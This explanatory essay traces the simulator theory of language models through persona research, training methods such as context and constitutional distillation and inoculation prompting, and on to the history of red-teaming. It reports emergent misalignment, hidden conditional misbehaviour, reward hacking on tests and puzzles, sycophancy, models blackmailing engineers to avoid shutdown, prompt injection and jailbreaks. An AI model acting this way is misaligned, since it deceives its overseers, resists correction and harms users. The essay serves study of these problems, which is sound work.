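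The same idea gives a different account of some false statements. If a model finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may name France as the champion. On this account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, so calling its answer a lie or an honest mistake would wrongly assume that the model has beliefs and intentions.

### What the equation leaves open

The sum over authors is a rule of probability and can't be false, so the theory lies in the claim about who the authors are. In the example with the typo, the model was right 82% of the time before the typo. Either a mixture of careful and careless writers or a single writer who is right 82% of the time would produce this figure. The blogger Cleo Nardo acknowledged this difficulty in comments on a post about the theory, warning that if a model can be divided into characters in many ways, the theory may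 be ill-defined, arbitrary or trivial.

Longer texts can help distinguish the two cases. If the model imitates a mixture of authors, mistakes should cluster, because a text with one mistake probably has a careless author who will make more, whereas a single writer's mistakes would be spread evenly. The Codex experiment found something like clustering. To be useful, the theory therefore has to predict which qualities of a text will change together.

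Eliezer Yudkowsky raised another objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model has to factor each number to predict the primes that follow, which is much harder. Predicting an author can therefore require more ability than being that author, and "imitator" suggests a limit that doesn't exist. *Simulators* had already argued that a predictor could surpass the people it learned from, so the disagreement is more about the word than the theory.

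Generating text is a simulation in the sense that a learned rule extends the text one token at a time. The word "simulator" can also suggest that the network contains little models of people, but that doesn't follow. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly took no position on whether it contains them.

### The Waluigi Effect

In March 2023, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) used the theory to predict that training a model to have a desirable quality makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The name comes from Nintendo's video games, in which Luigi is a hero and Waluigi is his villainous counterpart.

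Nardo's example is a prompt in which a character called Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. A reader might take Bob at his word, or might suspect that the story is set in a country that has banned croissants, and that Bob secretly loves them and will soon join the rebellion. The model's predictions have to allow for both possibilities.

Three things were thought to make the second Bob likely. Rules tend to appear near examples of people breaking them, so a forum that forbids a subject has probably had trouble with it. Describing a character takes a lot of information, but once that's done, reversing the character takes very little more. And stories usually give a hero an opponent with the opposite traits.

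Nardo then argued that a long conversation would tend to end with the model playing the villain. A villain can pretend to be polite, so polite replies never rule the villain out, but a single abusive reply permanently rules out the polite character, who would never be abusive.

Readers quickly found a flaw. Each polite reply makes the villain a little less likely, even though it doesn't rule the villain out, and these small changes add up. One reader imagined a hero who always writes A and an impostor who writes A or B with equal probability. If both are equally likely at the start, each A doubles the odds on the hero. However long the conversation lasts, the chance that a B appears never exceeds 50%, because only the impostor can write one. In general, the chance that an ideal predictor with unlimited memory ever reveals a villain is no higher than the villain's probability at the start.

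Another reader pointed out that models have limited memory. If the model's memory holds only the last ten replies, the probability of the impostor can't fall below 1 in 1,025. The chance of a B is then at least 1 in 2,050 at every step, so one will eventually appear. If the impostor then stops pretending and writes only B, the hero never returns.

Nardo accepted that the original mathematics was probably wrong and that the change is not inevitable, but maintained that short memory favours the villain. The size of this effect depends heavily on how long the memory is. With a memory of 20 replies instead of ten, the average wait for a B rises from about 2,000 replies to about two million. Current models can take in far more than 20 replies, so in this toy model the villain would almost never appear through forgetting.

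The evidence from real models was thin. Nardo cited conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released the month before, turned hostile and did not become friendly again. Users had picked out these conversations because they were strange. A hostile reply also stays in the text the model continues, so it would encourage more hostility whether or not the chatbot had been concealing a villain.

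Testing the central claim, which is about training, would mean measuring how hard it is to elicit the bad behaviour from a model before and after training it to be good. Neither Nardo nor the readers did this. Nardo argued that preference training would not remove a villain who always behaved well in front of the trainers. One reader replied that training can strengthen only characters that influence the model's answers during training, so a villain who never appears gains no advantage over the hero. A later critique, *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023), argued that if a quality and its opposite are both simple and already common in the training text, training for the quality shouldn't make its opposite easier to elicit.

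### A character that stays the same

*Simulators* and the paper by Shanahan and colleagues both focus on base models, but most people use assistants, which seem to have a stable character. In every new conversation, an assistant usually has the same manner, describes itself the same way and refuses the same things. "An imitator of many authors" therefore seems a poor description of an assistant, because it nearly always sounds like the same author.

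The theory can account for this if training has raised one author's share to almost 100%. Lin notes that long, cautious instructions and low-temperature sampling also help create the familiar assistant voice. But if the assistant is always the author, only one term in the sum over authors matters, and the sum explains nothing about ordinary use.

Later training also weakens janus's argument that the model has no stake in what it writes. The argument assumed that the model's own writing was never scored during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text and its reward depends on the result. Reasoning models get a great deal of this training, often on long tasks, so they could in principle learn to pursue results in a way that GPT-3's training did not encourage.

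In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan still held that there is nobody behind the parts a chatbot plays. People also play different parts in different company, but a person's body and biological needs persist from one part to the next, and a chatbot has neither.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a less comfortable account in the essay *the void* (2025). In 2021, researchers at Anthropic had a base model continue conversations between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. No such assistant existed at the time, so the training text contained no real examples of one. A good predictor of text infers what the speaker is like, but the script described how the assistant talked and included hardly anything about what it wanted or what its existence was like.

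According to nostalgebraist's essay, models fill in the assistant's undefined character with whatever material is available, including science fiction about dangerous machines, transcripts of earlier chatbots, and the writings of people who fear AI. The assistant's manner can then be very stable while its deeper character remains undecided. The essay is an interpretation and reports no experiment, but it implies that writing about AI affects how later models behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, supports this. They trained small models from scratch and found that adding documents about badly behaved AI made the resulting assistants behave worse, while documents about well-behaved AI made them behave better.

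### Insecure code and a bad character

If training selects a character, teaching a model one unusual habit should also bring in other traits of the sort of person who has that habit, whereas the effects should stay narrow if training only adjusts separate habits. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published a relevant result in *Emergent Misalignment*.

"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was much lower on a broader set.

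In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user said it was for a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly malicious. The same code now came from an assistant helping a teacher instead of one deceiving a customer.

The simulator view would predict this result, though few of its supporters had done so in advance. The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the model has a general tendency to be harmful or harmless, and it is easier for training to shift that tendency than to instil a narrow rule about code. Such a tendency needn't belong to any character. Nor does the result test the Waluigi Effect, because Betley and colleagues trained the model on bad behaviour, while Nardo's claim was about training on good behaviour.

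*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can leave the problem in place but make it appear only in certain contexts. The researchers tried mixing helpful, honest and harmless answers with the insecure code, and tried training on such answers afterwards. A model trained this way may pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles the bad examples. In terms of the equation, the bad author's share is close to zero for most prompts and much higher for a few. Early prompters would have recognised this, since they had seen a few words of context change who GPT-3 seemed to be.

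### Looking for characters inside the network

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model represents anything like a character, so researchers have looked at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

OpenAI's researchers examined models like Betley's in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate patterns, called features. Ideally, each feature is active on one recognisable kind of text. The researchers compared the features before and after the harmful fine-tuning. One feature that had become stronger was most active, in the original training text, on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them.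 Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour.

This is better evidence than Betley's because it connects the new behaviour to something the model had learned from text about particular kinds of people. Harmful fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing pattern rather than created one. But the researchers chose the feature's name by reading the texts that activated it. The feature might represent a complete villainous character with its own aims, or only a villainous tone, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

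Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) started instead from chosen traits, such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. For each one, the researchers gave a model some prompts that encouraged the trait and others that discouraged it, then subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space. Pushing the activations along this direction made the model more malicious or more flattering, and measuring them along it before the model replied helped predict whether the reply would show the trait.

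The same directions also helped to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's character. This suggests that prompting a model to take on a character and training it to do so change the model in similar ways. However, the experiments used two fairly small open models and traits that the researchers had picked in advance. Subtracting one average from another will also always produce some direction, and a model could have a direction that controls flattery without representing any flattering characters.

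*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines the assistant's apparent stability. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters, recorded the activations for each character, and looked for the main ways the activations differed. The most important was how close a character was to the model's usual assistant. Consultants and analysts were near the assistant end of this axis, and ghosts and mystics were towards the other.

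When the researchers pushed a model away from the assistant's end, it became more willing to claim another identity and sometimes adopted a mystical style. Ordinary conversation could also cause models to drift. They stayed near the assistant's end while helping with code or writing, but moved away when users were emotionally distressed or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Preventing the models' activations from moving too far reduced harmful replies and did little harm to their other abilities.

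So the assistant is a real default, which answers the objection that its character is too stable for the theory. But training has attached the model to it only loosely. The axis also existed in the base models, where it was associated with helpful human types such as coaches. This supports the idea that later training builds the assistant partly from characters the model already had. It doesn't show that the assistant is only a blend of them, and which axis comes out as most important depends partly on which 275 characters the researchers included.

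In February 2026 Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic drew these findings together in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in its initial training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one predicts what an AI system will do by asking what the Assistant would do. This adapts the early prompters' theory to tuned models. It also explains Betley's control experiment, because training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, and helping a teacher suggests a different character from cheating a customer.

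Marks and colleagues left open how much of a model's behaviour this account explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, much as janus described GPT. At the other, something behind the Assistant does have aims and plays the character only when that is useful. Experiments on activations show that character traits exist inside models and affect what they write, but can't yet rule out other influences. Marks and colleagues were also unsure whether the account would still hold as companies put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and may produce behaviour that no character in its training text would have suggested.

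## How prompting knowledge entered training

A base model plays a character only while the prompt that sets up the character stays in the context window. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a prompt that made a base model act as a useful assistant, then trained a model to behave as if that prompt were always in its context window.

### Fourteen conversations

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up mainly of 14 sample conversations between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. In one, a person without internet access asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh. The assistant gives the result as it remembers it and asks the person to check the facts later. A real user's question came after the last sample, so the most likely continuation was a reply from the same assistant.

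This was ordinary few-shot prompting, except that the examples demonstrated a character instead of a task. It made models more helpful, honest and harmless on the researchers' tests, and larger models benefited more. It also made their writing less toxic. Small models did worse on some other tasks when given the prompt, an effect known as an alignment tax, but the largest models did almost as well with it as without it.

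Such a long prompt is awkward to use. GPT-3's context window could not have held it, and a model with a larger window still has to process it in every conversation. Askell and colleagues therefore moved its effect into the weights, by a method they called context distillation. They took a copy of the model and adjusted its parameters, θ, to minimise

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

Here C is the prompt and X is other text. p₀(X | C) is the probability the original model assigns to X with the prompt, and p_θ(X) is the probability the new model assigns to X without it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p_θ), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

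Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's question has just ended. The prompted model gives an 80% chance that an answer comes next and a 20% chance of another question, while the unprompted copy gives 30% and 70%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 0.53.

Once training has moved the copy's probabilities to 75% and 25%, the divergence is only about 0.007. The copy predicts that an answer will follow a question, even without the 14 conversations in its prompt.

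Training the model to predict the conversations themselves would have taught it to expect more text about their particular subjects, and there were only 14 conversations to learn from. Distillation can use any amount of text, because the prompted model supplies the training target each time.

People who compared the two versions preferred the one with the full prompt about 53% of the time, so distillation lost little. But it could only reproduce the prompt's effects, and the sample conversations left most of the assistant's values unspecified.

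### From examples to written principles

Anthropic next wrote some of those values down. In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues took a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to get harmful answers. They then prompted the model to point out what was harmful in its own answer, according to a written principle, and prompted it again to rewrite the answer. Finally, they fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers alone. As in context distillation, the resulting model kept the behaviour without needing the instructions in its prompt.

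In a second stage, the model read two answers to the same request and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced people's judgements of harmlessness in preference training, although people still judged helpfulness. In some versions the researchers first had the model reason about the choice using the phrase "Let's think step by step", so one of the prompters' tricks helped produce training data.

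A short list of principles is much easier to read and criticise than tens of thousands of individual ratings. But what a principle means in each case depends on the judging model, and that model's mistakes go into the training data.

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024) is even closer to the 2021 method. The researchers put the relevant safety policy in the prompt and had a model reason about it before answering. They then removed the policy from the prompt and trained on the reasoning and the answer, so that the model learned to recall the policy without seeing it.

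The documents have also become longer and more public. OpenAI has published and revised a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude of more than 20,000 words. Much of it describes the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have and explains why. Users had already seen an earlier version in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages from a document about its character that wasn't in the prompt. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had trained the model on the document.

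A model may not keep to the character its developer has written down for it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that its safety training had needed improvement after Claude 4. In fictional dilemmas, models from across the industry had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic had found the same kind of problem when it checked Claude 4 during training. It had also found that the models had become easier to misdirect with harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

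### Asking for bad behaviour on purpose

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in October 2025, instead uses a prompt during training to make the behaviour requested in the prompt less likely once the prompt is removed.

The method is meant for training data that teaches a useful skill and a bad habit together. In the simplest test in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with correct answers, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would pick up both traits and use them in other conversations. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction asked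 for capitals instead, the trained model used Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

Another experiment used a data set with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time, but it reliably answered in French when the Spanish instruction had been added to only the Spanish half of the training data.

The same method reduced the broad misbehaviour that follows training on insecure code. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example, and the trained model then gave far fewer malicious answers to ordinary questions. It still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the prompt described malice in general rather than insecure code. Training on harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also made models misbehave more widely, and the same prompt helped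 there too.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently had the same idea and adopted the name at Tan's suggestion. They tested it on smaller models in four settings.

| Skill in the training data | Unwanted habit | A sentence added during training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving Python problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | 0.57 |
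| Rating restaurant reviews | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user's wrong answers | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Abuse | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" | 0.69 |

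In the Python experiment, every solution in the training data cheated, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, the base model Qwen 2 wrote more correct solutions after training than before. It had apparently learned from the bad examples how to follow instructions and format code without also learning to cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, worked much worse.

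Both groups explain the effect by how much the model has left to learn. Training pushes a model harder towards an answer it was unlikely to give. For a single choice with probability P, the push is proportional to 1 − P. Suppose that a model cheats 1% of the time when asked for ordinary code and 80% of the time when told to cheat. An example of cheating then pushes with a strength of 0.99 under the ordinary prompt and 0.20 under the inoculation prompt. Under the inoculation prompt, the model can fit the data with little change, so there is little pressure on it to cheat in general.

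This is supported by the correlations in the table, which compare how strongly each sentence brought out the bad habit before training with how well it protected the model afterwards. Tan and colleagues found more support in an experiment where they first taught a small model that "You are Bob" meant it should speak Spanish. That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The equivalent sentence for Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

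But the explanation is incomplete. None of the sentences made the base Qwen 2 model cheat before training, presumably because it was bad at following instructions, yet some of them still protected it. The method is also as sensitive to wording as anything the early prompters dealt with. In the mathematics setting, it became much less effective when the sentence in the table began with "Respond" instead of "Behave".

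### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model may still have the bad habit but show it only with certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* tested this using a data set of 3,000 harmless answers and 90 that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, all written in the same unusual format. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on this data and asked its name in that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but gave it nearly every time when the researchers restored the training instruction.

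More worryingly, other instructions could bring the behaviour back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the behaviour in every run, and only wording very similar to that prompt revived it.

The same problem affects the control experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a user requested insecure code for a class. Tan and colleagues had interpreted that request as a kind of inoculation. When *Conditional misalignment* put ordinary questions inside a similar classroom request, GPT-4.1 models trained on the data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. They almost never did so without the request. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

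Similar wording only partly explains why a prompt triggers the bad behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the network's internal activations under different prompts. The closer a prompt's activations were to those of the training prompt, the more bad behaviour it brought back. Activation similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than text similarity did.

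Some of inoculation's apparent success may come from using a fixed training prompt rather than from asking for the bad behaviour. Riché and Warncke (2026) point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a model trained with any fixed prompt can learn to show its new traits only when it sees that prompt. Wanted traits can also fade when the prompt is absent, which might be why inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capitals less. Varying the prompt's wording across training examples reduced the problem.

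Some protection remains after allowing for this. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters, and a strong inoculation prompt cut their rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that asked for the bad trait protected the models better than placebo prompts did.

Researchers have tried several repairs. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, add clean examples under varied prompts, including ones that forbid the bad behaviour, to teach the model more precisely when the behaviour belongs. They report that this narrows the range of prompts that can revive the behaviour and preserves the wanted trait. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the English instruction with an invented "quarantine" token that nobody would use by accident, but English synonyms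 for the token often brought the bad behaviour back. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) instead uses a small removable set of weights, which users cannot type into a prompt.

Trial and error with prompts is still part of the work. The researchers who built the adapters found that their English inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, possibly because the model refused. They generated ten rewordings of one prompt and kept the best, which asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

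The first experiments used only fixed examples, but developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied inoculation to two small models that could earn a reward by cheating on arithmetic puzzles. The models cheated almost every time during training but hardly ever after the instruction was removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites other work in which the protection was only partial. *Conditional misalignment* reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its own models and found that it substantially reduced broad misbehaviour.

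Training a model on its own answers seems to reduce the hidden behaviour. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. With the training prompt restored, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the false answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. Qwen3-32B showed no such benefit.

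Even if inoculation completely stops a model from agreeing with a user's wrong answer, the model still has to give the right one, and *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely did. Developers must also know about a bad habit before they can ask for it. Inoculation also left two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to obey requests for bad behaviour, which would make them easier to misuse.

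The subtitle of *Inoculation Prompting* by Tan and colleagues originally stated that the method "can suppress" a trait. The conference version has the more modest "can reduce".

### Are bugs real?

Prompters also noticed that training could make a model's answers less varied. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which the AI safety company Conjecture published in November 2022, janus compared the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-002, the tuned version on which Kojima and colleagues had tested "Let's think step by step". Asked "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, the base model gave a different kind of answer each time. The tuned model nearly always replied that there is no one answer to the question, and it gave many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99%.

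janus called this mode collapse, a term from research on image generators that keep producing the same few pictures. Asked for a random number up to 100, the base model spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned model strongly favoured 97. When janus changed words in the middle of its answer about bugs, the text adjusted to the change and then usually returned to the same ending.

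Some readers suggested that training had, in effect, only lowered the temperature, so janus tried raising it. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the output turned into nonsense. Raising the temperature can produce nonsense well before it restores variety. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99%, one sensible alternative has 0.99%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.4, the most likely token still has about 95%. At 1.9 it has 59%, the sensible alternative has only 5%, and the nonsensical tokens together have 36%.

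janus originally blamed RLHF in the post, whose title included the words "due to RLHF". janus then learned from several credible sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained that way. OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned the model on human-written answers and on model outputs that reviewers had given the top score. janus had discussed the supposed cause with dozens of people over several months without being corrected, and apologised for helping to spread the mistake.

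The observations were still good, because anyone with access could repeat them. The explanation was a guess about OpenAI's training methods, which prompting could not reveal. It was a reasonable guess, because ordinary training on text penalises unjustified confidence, while reinforcement learning can reward a model for repeating whatever scores well. Paul Christiano had told janus about one such case at OpenAI, in which a model rewarded too heavily for positive sentiment steered every story towards a wedding party.

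Later measurements suggest that RLHF is partly responsible for mode collapse after all. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in its RLHF-trained successor, and some cases in which RLHF models were more varied than base models. But in 2024 Robert Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF directly with supervised fine-tuning, and found that RLHF made a model's answers to the same prompt much less varied. It also helped the model handle unfamiliar inputs. The two findings may differ because the supervised training differed. Reviewers had already selected many of the outputs used to train text-davinci-002, so it learned people's preferences without reinforcement learning.

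In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to those preferences. People who rate answers tend to favour familiar-sounding text, even between two answers of equal quality. If preference training works perfectly on such ratings, the probabilities of equally good answers become

p(new) ∝ p(base)^γ, with γ greater than 1.

With γ = 2, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. janus's test suggests that something else also happened to text-davinci-002, since a higher temperature did not restore its variety.

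Zhang and colleagues propose another prompt as the remedy. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from a direct request, so training had not destroyed all the variety. janus had found something similar in 2022. When text-davinci-002 was told to act as a Python interpreter running a random-number program, its outputs were more evenly distributed than those of the original GPT-3.

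## From prompt tinkering to red-teaming

Most early prompters were trying to get something useful out of GPT-3. The same skill can get a model to do things its developer tried to prevent. Branwen pointed out in 2020 that if people can program a model with prompts, they can also hack it with prompts, and gave AI Dungeon players as an early example. Companies now pay people to attack their models this way, a practice called red-teaming, so they can fix weaknesses before somebody exploits them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the name to the US military, which by the 1960s was using it for the side that represented the Soviet Union.

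### The naming of prompt injection

Developers soon built GPT-3 into other software. When a program passes outside text to a language model, the model can obey instructions in that text instead of the developer's. Riley Goodside, who often posted GPT-3 experiments on Twitter, published several examples of this on 11 September 2022. The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

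Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs commands that an attacker types into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one piece of text. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that such attacks were no longer just amusing and that he could not think of a reliable defence.

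As with step-by-step prompting, others had found the problem before the people who made it famous. The security company Preamble reported it to OpenAI in emails, the first dated 3 May 2022, which it later published in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Preamble had kept its discovery private to give OpenAI time to respond, so other developers had no warning until Goodside's posts.

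### Testing for fun

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within hours people were sharing screenshots of "jailbreaks", in which they had got it to break its rules. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of these people that December and January. They started with those most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included research scientists, a game designer, an artist, a professional security tester and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The acknowledgements name Goodside and Willison among the participants.

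The activity had no settled name. Six people called it prompt engineering and four called it red-teaming, while others suggested alchemy, scrying or spellcasting. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and one hoped to be hired to do it. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models in public.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but they recruited people who shared their results openly, and few people would admit to a crime in a recorded interview. So the study can't show that most people who attack language models mean well.

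The interviewees described their skill much as Branwen had described prompting, as something they could do better than they could explain. One relied on snap judgements about what would work. Another rejected the word "toolbox", because people know what a tool does, and preferred a "pile of powders and potions". This person thought talking about magic kept people honest by reminding them how little they understood. Inie and colleagues asked interviewees to share their screens and attack a model during the interview, to capture knowledge they couldn't put into words.

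Two interviewees compared the work to improvised theatre. They read each reply closely and used it to choose what to try next, and they borrowed and altered one another's ideas in group chats. Several also tried to persuade the models as they might have persuaded a person. This approach has lasted. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton and elsewhere found that ordinary persuasion could get newer models to comply with objectionable requests.

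Professional testers learned from the hobbyists. A member of one company's red team recalled starting with a methodical academic framework. For the next systems, the team went back to what Twitter users had been doing for six months and built new tools from that.

Few hobbyists kept organised records of their prompts or the replies, although many thought they should. They relied on scattered documents, screenshots and memory. One interviewee described people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and announce that the model is 12% toxic. That figure applies only to the one prompt, which they had chosen because it worked. To draw conclusions about the model in general, a tester has to decide in advance which prompts to try, how to judge the replies and which attempts to count.

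### Counting the attempts

Anthropic had tried this a few months earlier on a much larger scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 people in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. They made 38,961 attempts. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the tester chose the more harmful one. Afterwards the tester rated the attempt from 0 (failure) to 4 (great success).

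The testers did not know which model they were talking to. The models came in four types, each in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Two types relied on a preference model, a separate model trained on the testers' choices to score replies for harmlessness.

| Type | How it worked | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation in the prompt | 5,152 | Baseline |
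| Prompted | 14 sample conversations with a good assistant | 21,957 | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and kept the two that scored best | 3,981 | Hardest to attack |
| RLHF | Trained to write replies that score well | 7,871 | Scored as harder to attack as size increased |

Askell and colleagues introduced the 14 conversations in 2021 and found that they made models less toxic on a fixed set of test prompts. The conversations made no clear difference against people who could change their approach after each reply. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the results differed because the fixed prompts were less adversarial than these people. A developer who relied on the earlier test would have overestimated how much protection the conversations gave.

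Rejection sampling worked best by both the testers' ratings and the preference model's scores. But the researchers thought that the models that used it often seemed harmless because they were evasive, and a test that measures only harm doesn't penalize an assistant for avoiding difficult subjects.

Larger RLHF models were harder to attack as measured by the preference model's scores, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. RLHF had trained these models to score well on that same preference model, so its scores are poor independent evidence of how hard the models were to attack.

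People did not agree on what counted as success either. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations, and compared their ratings with those of the original testers. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. It was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Suppose that raters call 35% of attempts successful, which is roughly the share that testers claimed across the whole experiment. Two raters would then agree by chance 0.35² + 0.65² ≈ 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.49 means that they actually agree on

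0.545 + 0.49 × (1 − 0.545) ≈ 77%

of the attempts, and disagree on almost one in four. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so some of this disagreement was about the meaning of the word.

The large number of attempts didn't guarantee that the testers had covered every kind of harm. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, which rewarded speed, and some testers used one template repeatedly, changing only a few words. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the data. When a tester asked for dangerous chemistry, the researchers couldn't tell whether that tester knew enough to judge the answer.

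The exercise provided training data as well as measurements. The testers' choices between replies trained the preference model, so their improvised attacks helped make later assistants harder to attack.

### Models that write the tests

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had a model write tests, because paying people to write them is slow and expensive. The target was a chatbot based on the company's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. One copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller classifier model, trained to recognise offensive replies, marked the answers.

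The researchers generated the questions with a common trick of early prompt engineers, giving the base model the start of a numbered list of questions and letting it continue the list. Writing a prompt for a new kind of test usually took them a few minutes of trial and error. A mediocre prompt was good enough, since only a few of the many thousands of questions had to expose a problem.

The model wrote half a million questions, and the classifier marked 3.7% of the answers as offensive, or 18,444 in all. Nobody could read that many conversations closely, so the result depends heavily on the classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of the answers really were offensive, and that the classifier caught 90% of these but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag

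500,000 × (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.01) = 18,350

answers, close to the actual figure, and about a quarter of them would be harmless. It would also miss 1,500 offensive ones. Perez and colleagues recommended having people or other classifiers check the results when false alarms are common. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) makes a related argument, that testers need to work out what counts as a failure, and how to measure it, before they start an automated search.

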